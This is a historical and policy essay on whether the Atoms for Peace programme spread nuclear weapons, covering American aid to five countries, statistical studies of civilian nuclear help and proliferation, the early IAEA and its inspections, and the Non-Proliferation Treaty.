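American planners may also have worried about the wrong quantity of bomb material. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching notes, explains the loose controls by saying that Washington mainly feared the diversion of hundreds of bombs' worth of material, enough for a knockout blow. A 40-megawatt reactor makes enough plutonium for about two bombs a year, so it would need about eighty years to make enough for 200. By that standard, one research reactor hardly mattered. But a country with a hostile neighbour might be satisfied with a few bombs, and the notes criticise the planners for ignoring how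 much harm a few could do.

### Who helped whom

The table separates American help from other countries' help in the five cases that critics mention most.

| Country | Main American help | Main help from elsewhere | Source of bomb material |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Heavy water, training | Canadian research reactor (Cirus) | Plutonium from Cirus, separated in an Indian plant |
| Israel | Small research reactor (Soreq), fuel, training | French reactor and separation plant (Dimona) | Plutonium from Dimona |
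| Pakistan | Small research reactor, fuel, training | European centrifuge designs, Chinese help | Uranium enriched in Pakistan |
| South Africa | Research reactor (Safari-1), fuel, training | Some foreign equipment and know-how | Uranium enriched in South Africa |
| Iran | Small research reactor (Tehran), fuel, training | Argentine fuel, centrifuges from Pakistani suppliers | No known bomb; uranium enriched in Iran |

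### India

Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, wanted his country to be the first to receive material under the new American export policy. In February 1955 the AEC sold India 10 tons of heavy water for Cirus, a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply with generous financing. According to Lavoy, the Americans were so eager that they offered the heavy water four years before the reactor was finished. They feared that Moscow and Beijing would try to draw India closer after Stalin's death.

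Cirus was a 40-megawatt reactor fuelled with natural uranium, a design well suited to producing plutonium. India promised to use the reactor and its heavy water for peaceful purposes, but it did not have to accept inspectors. Indian engineers then built a separation plant at Trombay, near Bombay, using chemistry that the United States had declassified, and Indian scientists designed the device. The government called the explosion peaceful and maintained that it had kept its promise.

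Canada supplied the Cirus reactor, the piece that would have taken India longest to replace. India also did much of the work itself, separating the plutonium and designing the device. Cirus needed heavy water to run, but the early American sale probably saved less time than it seems, because India had four years to find another seller, and Norway sold heavy water to Israel at the end of the decade.

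The sale also gave the United States something to bargain with. American officials could have asked for inspections at Cirus in exchange for the heavy water, but they accepted only a promise. If India had refused inspections, they would at least have learned something about its intentions.

The Americans were stricter on other occasions. In May 1955 Bhabha turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the essential safeguards, calling those safeguards "more or less of an insult". The Americans would consider a sale only if India accepted international safeguards. In early 1954, to judge by the dates of the memoranda that Lavoy cites, Bhabha had also asked for information on the effects of nuclear explosions, or else a joint station to collect airborne debris from them, and Washington refused. The request may have been innocent, since other countries'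 tests were spreading fallout.

American loans and grants to India's nuclear programme came to more than $93 million between 1954 and 1974. About three quarters went to the power station at Tarapur, which was under international safeguards and did not supply the plutonium for the test. The heavy water cost a small fraction of what Tarapur did but contributed much more to the bomb, so the amount spent is a poor guide to how much American help mattered.

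Lavoy says American officials never suspected Bhabha of trying to make weapons. This is hard to reconcile with Rabi's warning about India, which Lavoy also reports. Perhaps officials worried about what a future Indian government might do, without suspecting Bhabha himself. Inspections are meant to deal with that uncertainty.

### Israel

The 5-megawatt reactor that the United States supplied to Israel at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv, started up in 1960. It ran on highly enriched fuel and could make only a trivial amount of plutonium, and the United States had the right to inspect it. In 1957 France had agreed to build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, that used natural uranium and heavy water. Its official power was about 24 megawatts, enough by the rule of thumb to make plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. French firms also built the underground plant that separated the plutonium.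 Robichaud dates Israel's first bomb to 1967.

Lavoy lists Israel among the countries that diverted American assistance to military use. This claim is hard to support if it means that bomb material came from the American-supplied reactor at Soreq. It is more plausible if it refers to expertise, because Israeli scientists trained in American laboratories and gained practice on that reactor. But Israel also had capable physicists of its own and close contacts with French laboratories.

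Atoms for Peace probably helped Israel more as cover than through direct help. When the American government discovered Dimona in late 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. By then dozens of countries were building research reactors with foreign help, so his explanation sounded less strange than it would have ten years earlier. But France had its own reasons to help Israel, and there is little sign that it would have refused without Eisenhower's speech.

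### Pakistan and South Africa

Pakistan had no nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace, and Lavoy thinks the United States made Pakistan want one. The United States supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started up in 1965. American laboratories also trained some of the people who later ran Pakistan's programme, including Munir Ahmad Khan, who studied at Argonne and became head of the country's atomic energy commission in 1972.

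Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, called for a bomb in 1972, after the country's defeat by India. *Distillations* traces Pakistan's commitment to an arsenal to India's later nuclear test, which certainly made the work more urgent. It also says that Pakistan used a Canadian reactor and scientists trained under Atoms for Peace, but the first Pakistani weapons used enriched uranium, not plutonium from that reactor. Pakistan enriched the uranium in centrifuges based on designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and China also helped. American help supplied much of the early staff and institutions, but not the material or the method.

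South Africa's American-supplied research reactor, Safari-1, started up in 1965 and used highly enriched fuel. Inspectors had access to it, and South Africa did not use it to make bomb material. Instead, South Africa built its own enrichment plant and used the uranium to make six weapons, which Robichaud says it dismantled in 1989. American training had strengthened the scientific staff the project relied on.

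Military trade unrelated to Eisenhower's programme also helped build up South Africa's uranium industry. In the early 1950s the United States and Britain were buying South African uranium for their own weapons. Critics who blame every later capability on peaceful help can easily miss this kind of trade.

### Iran

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957 and supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967. Its first fuel was about 93 per cent U-235. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution, and Argentina later provided fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent.

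The Tehran reactor was too small, and its fuel too enriched, to be a useful source of plutonium. But IAEA inspectors later established that Iranian scientists had secretly irradiated uranium there around 1990 and separated far less than a gram of plutonium. This would have taught them some of the chemistry, but it left them far from a bomb.

The reactor had its greatest effect through its need for fuel. When the Argentine fuel began to run out, Iran asked for more, and negotiations over an exchange failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching its own uranium to nearly 20 per cent, citing the reactor's need for fuel. This was well past the 3.5 per cent used in power stations, and it completed most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. The reactor did need fuel, so even governments that suspected another motive found the explanation hard to dismiss.

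Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from A. Q. Khan's network, not from the United States, and then built up the industry on its own. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the Tehran reactor did not need. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month. Iran then cut back its cooperation with IAEA inspectors, which makes the condition of the Tehran reactor in 2026 hard to establish.

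American help gave Iran its first reactor and some of its first specialists, and the reactor gave a later government a reason to enrich uranium further. The American officials who supplied the reactor were helping an ally, but the later government came to power by overthrowing that ally. An agreement that relied on the first recipient's good intentions could not deal with a change of government.

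### Weiss and Lavoy

Fifty years after the speech, Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who had worked on American non-proliferation law, asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether Atoms for Peace had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that the question had been settled for some time, and that "the answer is yes". As Lavoy quotes him, Weiss was asking whether the programme had helped some countries build more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had. This is a narrower claim than saying the programme made them want the bomb, and the Indian case supports it well.

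Lavoy called this verdict "correct but somewhat incomplete". He accepts that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build a bomb without the programme. But he credits Atoms for Peace with the IAEA, the idea of nuclear safeguards and the norm against the spread of weapons. In his view, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was a refined version of what Eisenhower had started. He also says these controls detected and stopped attempts to turn civilian work to military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

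William Potter, in *Atoms for Peace Program*, concludes that the programme made it easier for some states to pursue weapons. A writer in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) accepts that it sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but argues that secrecy could not have stopped this and that the rules would probably not have existed without the programme. The IAEA has an obvious interest in this view, since it owes its existence to Eisenhower's proposal.

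Some critics overstate the role of Atoms for Peace in the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, before Eisenhower proposed the programme, yet a writer in Persuasion lists both, along with France and India, as countries that used "peaceful" nuclear plants to make bombs. The later Soviet and British reactors show that the technology could serve both civilian and military purposes, but they don't show what the programme did.

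Lavoy's strongest evidence is how few countries built the bomb. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, expected that eight more might do so within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by 1973, and India and South Africa followed later. That was far fewer than he feared, but it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Atoms for Peace. Robichaud gives more weight to governments deciding they did not need a bomb, and to American protection for allies, later treaties and the threat of sanctions.

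The disagreement depends partly on what we compare the programme with. Lavoy and the IAEA Bulletin have a good case if the alternative was a return to secrecy, because Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union could all supply reactors. Weiss's verdict looks stronger if the alternative was the same American help with mandatory inspections. Rabi was urging effective controls in 1955, so this was more than hindsight. Some of the best evidence for Weiss's verdict comes from Lavoy, who writes that American officials did not enforce their own rules strictly enough.

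If the United States had insisted on inspections as a condition of supplying the heavy water, India might have turned to Moscow, and other suppliers might have asked for less. But the condition would at least have forced India to choose between inspections and a delay. Five well-known cases cannot show how often peaceful help led to a weapons programme, since most of the countries that took American reactors never tried to build a bomb.

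## Does peaceful nuclear help lead to weapons programmes in general?

Peaceful nuclear help probably raises the risk somewhat, but most countries that receive it never try to build a bomb. Political scientists have compared well over a hundred countries across several decades and found good evidence that help with making bomb material raises a country's chance of getting the bomb. They disagree about the effect of training and reactors, which made up most of what Atoms for Peace supplied.

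By 2009, 28 countries had begun, built or inherited a power reactor and had never pursued a weapon. Early observers had expected a much closer link between nuclear ability and weapons. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, claimed that every country able to build atomic weapons had so far done so, a remark Robichaud quotes in Asterisk. The ability alone was clearly not enough, so the useful question is how much peaceful help changes the odds of a weapons programme.

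### Four studies and what they counted

The four main studies are Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), and Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). They disagree in good part because each counted a different kind of help.

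| Study | Help counted | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of every kind | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | Both more likely, especially for threatened countries |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb material or bomb design | Getting the bomb | Risk about eight times as high |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle | Pursuing or getting the bomb | More likely |
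| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | No clear effect |

Researchers usually make one record, called a country-year, for each country in each year. They note what peaceful nuclear help the country had received, whether it started a weapons programme or got a bomb, and other facts that might matter, such as its wealth and its enemies. Then they check whether countries started programmes or got bombs more often after help than without it.

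Fuhrmann's data set is the broadest, covering more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found a link to weapons programmes even for help that most people consider innocent, such as training scientists and supplying research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If he is right, the small reactors that Eisenhower's government gave away carried a proliferation risk.

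### Help with bomb material

Kroenig used a much narrower definition of assistance. He counted a country as helped only if a more advanced nuclear state had given it weapons-grade material in quantity, a bomb design, or help building a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He left out scientific exchanges, fuel services, and research and power reactors.

By this definition, twelve countries received sensitive help between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (a quarter) had the bomb by 2000, namely China, Israel and Pakistan. Six of the other 140 or so countries (about 4 per cent) also got it.

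Kroenig gives practical reasons why this help should matter. The cylinders in an enrichment centrifuge spin at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often wreck them. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant worked. Iraq, which had to do much more on its own, tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most. Outside help can also bring a country close to a bomb before other governments notice and object.

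Kroenig estimated that sensitive help made a country about eight times as likely to get the bomb at any given time, after adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, the figure was about four times. These estimates are rough because only nine countries got the bomb in the period. The standard error he reports implies a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 28 times for the first estimate. The result held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan in turn.

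Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that failed to build a bomb partly because suppliers kept turning it away, but his own list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium separation from 1980. Japan, Taiwan, Brazil and Algeria are also on the list, and none of them built a bomb. Most countries that received even this most dangerous kind of help did not build one.

### Power reactors

Miller studied power reactors because governments today argue mostly about countries that want nuclear electricity. His data run from 1954, when the first Soviet nuclear power station opened, to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51 per cent of country-years, about two and a half times the 0.20 per cent rate for countries without one.

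The percentages that seem to strongly support Fuhrmann rest on very few countries. Only about 15 weapons programmes began in 6,198 country-years, 4 of them in countries with reactors. If reactors had made no difference, we would expect about 2 of the 15 to have begun in countries with reactors, so the difference is roughly two countries. One of the four was Iran, which had suspended its reactor project during its war with Iraq and began weapons work in the same period. Without Iran, the statistical case for a link is much weaker.

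Rich industrial countries are both more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs. When Miller allowed for income and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high for countries with a reactor programme, a difference he could not distinguish from no effect. Having a large industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine versions of the calculation, reactor programmes were associated with slightly fewer weapons programme starts.

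Miller admits that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could miss a real effect. His figures are evidence against the idea that reactors usually lead to bombs, but they don't rule out that a reactor programme doubles a small risk.

He also suggests that the link is weak because reactors attract attention and create dependence. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the cases where the country had a power reactor programme, and in 52 per cent where it had none. They were not much more accurate about the countries with reactors, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes far more often. Still, a government that wants to hide a bomb project is worse off if foreign analysts are already suspicious. The United States also imposed sanctions about three times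 as often on weapons-seeking countries with power programmes as on those without them.

Dependence mattered because few countries make reactor fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear work. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon make half its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, though probably more because it depended on the United States for its defence.

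### How a multiplied risk can still be small

Suppose a country without a nuclear help agreement has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of starting a weapons programme, about Miller's rate for countries without power reactors, and that signing an agreement triples the chance to 0.6 per cent. Over thirty years, the chance of starting a programme is 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6 per cent, without an agreement. With one, it is 1 − 0.994³⁰, or about 17 per cent.

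If 100 countries sign agreements and 100 do not, about 17 in the first group and 6 in the second start a weapons programme. The agreements have produced 11 extra programmes, which is serious because each one might end in a bomb. But 83 of the 100 recipients never start one. In such a world, Fuhrmann could be right that help spreads the bomb, even though predicting a programme in any given recipient would usually be wrong.

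Researchers who estimate the multiplier from past cases have very few weapons programmes to study. Miller notes that earlier statistical work had already found more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of the spread of nuclear weapons. With so few cases, some of those predictors probably arose by chance, and a single doubtful case can change the result for any of them.

### Countries that already wanted a bomb

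The example's figures could also come about if the agreements had no effect. Suppose 23 of the 200 countries had wanted a bomb from the beginning, and 17 of them signed agreements to get trained physicists and a respectable reason to buy equipment, while the other 6 did not. This selection problem is the main difficulty with all four studies. The countries that get help may differ from the others in ways that also affect whether they seek a bomb.

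Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that governments give peaceful nuclear help mostly for strategic reasons, to their allies, their enemies' enemies, and fellow democracies. These choices could bias, in either direction, a comparison of countries that did and didn't receive help. A country that shares a supplier's enemy probably lives in a dangerous neighbourhood and has its own reasons to want a bomb, so help will look more harmful than it is. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb, so help will look safer than it is.

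Sensitive help is probably given even less randomly. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that states provide it when it would constrain an enemy and withhold it when it would threaten the supplier. France helped Israel when both were hostile to Egypt. A supplier trying to constrain an enemy will look for a country determined enough to use the help.

Kroenig made the most thorough attempt to deal with this. He matched each country-year in which a state received sensitive help to the most similar country-year without it, and compared the pairs. Before matching, 75 per cent of the helped group had a large industrial base, against 23 per cent of the others. After matching, the figures were 75 and 73 per cent, and the two groups were nearly equal in how often they had a long-standing rival. Matching raised the estimated risk with help from about 8 times the risk without it to more than 13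 times.

However, he could match countries only on things he could measure, and he couldn't measure how badly a government wanted the bomb. His comparison among countries that already had weapons programmes partly addresses this, since all of them wanted the bomb to some degree. The effect there was about half as large, as we would expect if part of the original link came from ambition. Even among these countries, the most determined governments may have been the ones that found suppliers.

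Miller compared each year's reactors with the following year's weapons decisions, so that a weapons programme could not count as the result of a reactor that came after it. He adjusted for income, industry, alliances and rivalries, but not for things a reactor programme might itself cause, such as an increase in nuclear engineers. If reactors lead to bombs by increasing the number of engineers, comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would hide the effect. A one-year gap is short, however, because a government can easily begin a reactor five years before it takes the formal steps toward a weapon that researchers count as a start.

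Besides statistics, Fuhrmann used short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, where one can see whether peaceful help or interest in weapons came first. Pakistan's history supports him well, because the country had no nuclear programme before American help arrived. India's is less clear, because Bhabha seems to have requested information on nuclear explosions before the heavy water sale, so he may already have been thinking about weapons.

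Selection is a particular worry for Brown and Kaplow's finding because the IAEA gives technical aid to states that request it. A government quietly considering a bomb would have good reason to request training in the fuel cycle (the work from mining and enriching uranium to handling used fuel), but so would a government that only wanted power stations.

Ariel Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, points out that governments also offer cooperation agreements to persuade a country to give up a weapons programme it already has. Under the 1994 deal with North Korea, for example, the country froze its plutonium work and an international group was to build it power reactors. Because this kind of help comes after a weapons programme has started, it should not distort studies of which countries start one, provided the researcher gets the dates right. But it could distort studies of which countries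 succeed in building a weapon. If such offers work, some of the countries that received help will be ones that gave up their programmes, which will make help in general look safer than it was.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Fuhrmann and Miller classify some countries differently because Fuhrmann looks at agreements and Miller looks at reactors. Miller notes that more than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power station. Fuhrmann counts such countries as recipients of peaceful help from the time they signed, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all pursued nuclear weapons and make up five of the seven countries on Miller's list that did so without an energy programme. Israel, another of the seven, had an American research reactor.

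Many of the countries in Miller's comparison group had received some nuclear help, in the form of research reactors, trained scientists or signed agreements. He says he excluded research reactors because he wanted to study energy programmes, which makes sense for his question. But he can therefore be right about power stations while Fuhrmann is right about the wider trade.

Fuhrmann's count of agreements is also an imperfect measure of nuclear help, because many countries signed agreements and then did little. The count may show how keen a government was on nuclear technology, or how many friends it had, as much as how much help it received. The 2,000 agreements also come from every supplier, under rules that changed greatly between 1950 and 2000. Sungyeol Choi and Il Soon Hwang (2015), among others, have argued that the danger is greatest when suppliers compete, because each is tempted to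 ask for weaker controls than its rivals. An average over fifty years mixes those periods with ones when suppliers competed less.

In 2010, Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor each responded to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig also believes that foreign help spreads nuclear weapons, but his 2009 article had classed scientific exchanges and reactors as less relevant to a weapons programme, whereas Fuhrmann thought no peaceful help was safe.

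Both could be partly right, since Kroenig studied which countries acquire nuclear weapons and Fuhrmann also studied which ones start weapons programmes. Training and a small reactor might persuade a government that a bomb is within reach without supplying the material it would need. Kroenig's finding is better supported, though, because his mechanism is direct, his comparison is tighter, and his result changed little when he varied the method. Fuhrmann's claim about training and research reactors is plausible but more exposed to the selection problem, because almost any government with nuclear ambitions, civilian or military, would want both.

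### Atoms for Peace itself

None of the four researchers isolated the effect of the American programme of the 1950s. Doing so would mean comparing countries that signed agreements with Washington in those years with similar countries that did not. Few good comparisons exist because the United States signed with so many friendly countries, and the countries that did not sign were often in the Soviet bloc or had little interest in nuclear science.

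Kroenig's finding is the strongest, but it has little direct bearing on Atoms for Peace. The suppliers on his list are the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, Germany and Pakistan, not the United States. India is not listed as a recipient, although Indian engineers built their separation plant with chemistry that the Americans had published. Kroenig counted only help from one state to another, so his data leave out publications open to everyone, and India counts as having got the bomb on its own. By his count, the American government did not hand over the most dangerous technology, but his data can't show how much the declassified papers contributed.

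Miller used a list, compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way, of seventeen countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Nine of them received American reactors, fuel or heavy water for peaceful use at some stage: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Atoms for Peace could therefore be responsible for at most about half of these attempts, if all nine countries had sought a bomb because of that help. That is very unlikely, since most of them had a hostile neighbour or a regional rival, and Israel had help from France. A more reasonable guess is that Atoms for Peace led a few of them to start, or to start sooner, with Pakistan the best candidate. Four of the nine eventually built weapons.

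American help could also discourage a weapons programme. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and making weapons plutonium in them would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors using ordinary water and enriched American fuel would be cheaper. The United States was keeping the price of that fuel low, partly to steer countries towards reactors less suited to making bombs, and the fuel came with inspections. Sweden chose the cheaper reactors and gave up on building a bomb, although Miller says dependence on American supplies was only one of its reasons.

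Like Sweden, India had received American heavy water, but it had its own uranium for Cirus and no inspectors there. Sweden risked losing its future fuel supplies if it broke its promise.

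## Did the promise restrain anyone?

Sweden kept its promise partly because it needed American fuel. Eisenhower had also made promises, in a speech to the General Assembly, but no other government had comparable leverage over the United States. From the mid-1960s, inspectors from the agency he proposed limited what many countries could do with imported reactors. But the American arsenal kept growing for fourteen years after the speech, and its steepest fall came only when the Cold War ended.

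### From a bank to an agency

A bank of bomb material could shrink both arsenals only if both great powers contributed to it. After Moscow responded to the American outline of the agency with its demand for a ban on atomic weapons, Henry Cabot Lodge told the General Assembly in November 1954 that the agency might work better as a clearing house. It would pass on requests for material without holding any itself.

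One of Eisenhower's four aims was to start reducing the stockpiles, but American officials had already told Moscow that the proposal was not meant to control weapons. That same month, according to the State Department, they described it instead as a way to create a climate in which disarmament might become easier. That promise was much easier to keep because nobody could measure whether the climate had improved.

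The United States, Britain and France drafted the agency's Statute in 1955 with five uranium-producing countries. In July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of U-235, diluted to below 20 per cent. Enriched to bomb grade, it would have made only about two bombs. By October Moscow also wanted the agency to hold material and employ inspectors, and the Americans returned to the idea of a bank. Twelve countries, now including the Soviet Union and India, wrote the bank into the Statute in the spring of 1956. The agency would have to accept, store and guard any bomb material that a member offered.

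The store never amounted to much. David Fischer, who worked for the agency from its beginnings and later wrote its history, says that members of Congress preferred the United States to supply countries directly so that they could decide who got American uranium. Fischer also recalled in *Looking back* (1987) that by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material and cheap nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, so a full store would have had few customers. The agency supplied small amounts for research. It was formally the supplier of power reactors for Mexico and Yugoslavia, but the equipment and fuel went straight from the manufacturers. It opened a real reserve of power-station fuel only in 2019, in Kazakhstan, and bought the uranium with donated money instead of drawing it from any country's arsenal.

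### India's objections to inspection

The bank had been the reason for the agency, and Eisenhower had hardly mentioned inspection in his speech. During the talks of 1956, inspection became the main purpose and the bank became secondary. The American delegation proposed detailed powers for inspectors, modelled on its own agreements for cooperation. Inspectors would be able to approve the design of a plant, demand records, go anywhere and speak to anyone dealing with the material. If a country broke its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors would report it to the Security Council.

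Homi Bhabha led the opposition for India. He had three main complaints:

- Inspecting natural uranium would favour countries that had their own, since they would not need to ask anyone for it.
- Inspection would follow the material through every later use. If a country put imported uranium in a reactor, the plutonium it made would also come under inspection, and so would any plutonium made from that. A country that accepted help once might never be free of inspectors.
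- The agency could require countries to deposit spare plutonium with it, which would put their programmes at the mercy of "23 gentlemen in Vienna".

Several developing countries compared the scheme to colonialism. They had a point, because the states that already had the bomb would not have to accept inspection. But the first two complaints also protected Cirus, the reactor India planned to run on natural uranium, and the plutonium it would make. France supported India on natural uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had supported inspectors the previous October but now generally tried to limit the agency's powers and budget.

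The Americans, with British and Canadian support, kept most of what they wanted, but India got a phrase into the Statute that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". More important, a country accepted inspection only if it took help through the agency or asked for inspectors. Membership itself legally required a country only to pay a share of the costs.

Late in the drafting, Thailand, probably prompted by the Americans, proposed a clause allowing a country to request agency inspection of any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspectors. Twelve years later, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most governments to do just that, Thailand's clause gave the agency the legal power to carry out those inspections.

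In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich concludes that governments adopted the controls that enough of them would accept, rather than the most reliable ones available. She also thinks Eisenhower's proposal was partly a claim to leadership and a way to make nuclear technology legitimate despite its risks. The American record supports her, because the United States worked hard to found the agency and then gave it little to do in its first years.

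### Washington and its customers

By the end of 1959 the United States had signed agreements for cooperation with 42 countries. Most of the agreements provided for the IAEA to take over inspection eventually, but the countries were in no hurry for that to happen. They found it simpler to deal with Washington or an American company, and many preferred American inspectors, whom they knew, to IAEA inspectors who might come from a hostile country.

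Eisenhower's own government dealt the IAEA its worst blow. In 1958 the United States negotiated a large nuclear power programme with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, and agreed that Euratom would inspect its own members. The IAEA's first head, Sterling Cole, a former Republican congressman, protested to Eisenhower by telegram. The American representative on the agency's Board warned that if the deal went through "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead because they wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany to it. They also had a practical argument, since Euratom already had a working inspection system and the IAEA did not. The agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

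Soviet leaders thus lost any prospect of international inspectors in West Germany, the country they most distrusted, and had even less reason to help the agency. In its first years, the agency's Board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for its inspection division.

Eisenhower's promise did constrain his officials, but it pushed them to keep exporting nuclear technology. While preparing for the 1956 conference, the Atomic Energy Commission worried that successfully spreading the technology would make it harder to control. Nobody knew whether inspection would work, and a task force thought that a single plutonium separation plant of moderate size would need forty full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would suffer a serious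 loss of face and other suppliers who cared less about the dangers would take over.

Both reasons were sensible, but both favored keeping the promise to share reactors over the promise to reduce stockpiles. A president who has publicly offered reactors to the world is embarrassed if he stops sending them. He faces much less embarrassment if he fails to begin reducing a secret stockpile, especially when he never promised an amount or a date.

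### What inspectors could see

The agency began inspection on a very small scale. To get it started, Canada and Japan placed three tons of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor under the agency's safeguards in 1959. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to check the design of a tiny reactor in Norway.

The Board's first general rules, approved in January 1961, covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts. Under further rules that June, inspectors normally had to give a week's notice, with their names and the items they wanted to see. The host government could reject an inspector, choose his route into the country and send its own officials with him.

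Inspectors work much like auditors. For each part of a plant, they take the amount of nuclear material present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". There is nearly always some, because nobody can measure liquids and powders exactly. In a 1967 trial at a separation plant in New York State, ten inspectors followed ten tons of used uranium fuel, and less than 0.3 per cent was unaccounted for.

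Such accuracy is impressive, but it may not be enough at a large plant. If a plant separated 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be 15 kilograms, more than the amount in two Nagasaki bombs. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether missing plutonium had been stolen or mismeasured, so they also use seals, cameras and visits.

The larger weakness in the 1960s was that inspectors had the right to see only the reactors and material that a supplier or the country itself had put under IAEA inspection. A country could therefore run an inspected reactor and an uninspected one at the same time. Two IAEA inspectors were in India on 18 May 1974, the day of its nuclear test, according to *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, Marc Reyes's 2024 review of Röhrlich's book. One of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers after wondering why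 people at his hotel were smirking. He had not missed anything at the Cirus reactor, because the agency had no right to inspect it.

India's claim that the explosion was peaceful also exposed a gap in the agency's agreements, which had forbidden using inspected material for "any military purpose" and so arguably left room for a peaceful explosion. From 1975 the agency required countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to rule out nuclear explosives of every kind.

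### Moscow changes its mind

Inspection became serious after June 1963, when the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, surprised the Board by saying that his government had always regarded inspection as the agency's most important task. Within five years the Board had inspection rules for reactors of every size, plutonium separation plants and fuel factories. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

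Fischer thinks the main cause was Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Moscow had helped China towards a bomb before the two countries became enemies. These reasons have little to do with Eisenhower's speech, but the speech had led to an agency with legal powers and a small staff of inspectors, which Washington and Moscow could use when their interests aligned.

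The United States then used its position as a supplier to insist on IAEA inspection in new and amended agreements, except with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected strenuously at first, but they needed American fuel and gave way. The peaceful programme did restrain its customers in this period, about ten years after Eisenhower launched it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries whose imported nuclear material was inspected could still build a bomb with their own material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, members without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested weapons before 1967, could keep theirs, though France and China did not join until 1992.

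Two of the treaty's articles take up the two sides of Eisenhower's offer. Article IV recognizes every party's "inalienable right" to develop peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help others do so if they can. Countries could now claim as a right what he had offered as a gift. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

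Countries without the bomb pushed for Article VI. The matching drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only as an intention in the preamble. Mexico proposed making it an obligation, and other non-nuclear countries pressed for the same thing because they were being asked to give up the weapon permanently and wanted something in return.

The obligation is still loose, with no set number of warheads and no deadline, and a government can negotiate in good faith for decades without agreeing to anything. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held, in an advisory opinion, that the nuclear powers must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but the court cannot make them do so. The inspection rules for the other parties are much more exact. The agency's model agreement of 1971 has 116 paragraphs, and the agency can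 report a violation to the Security Council.

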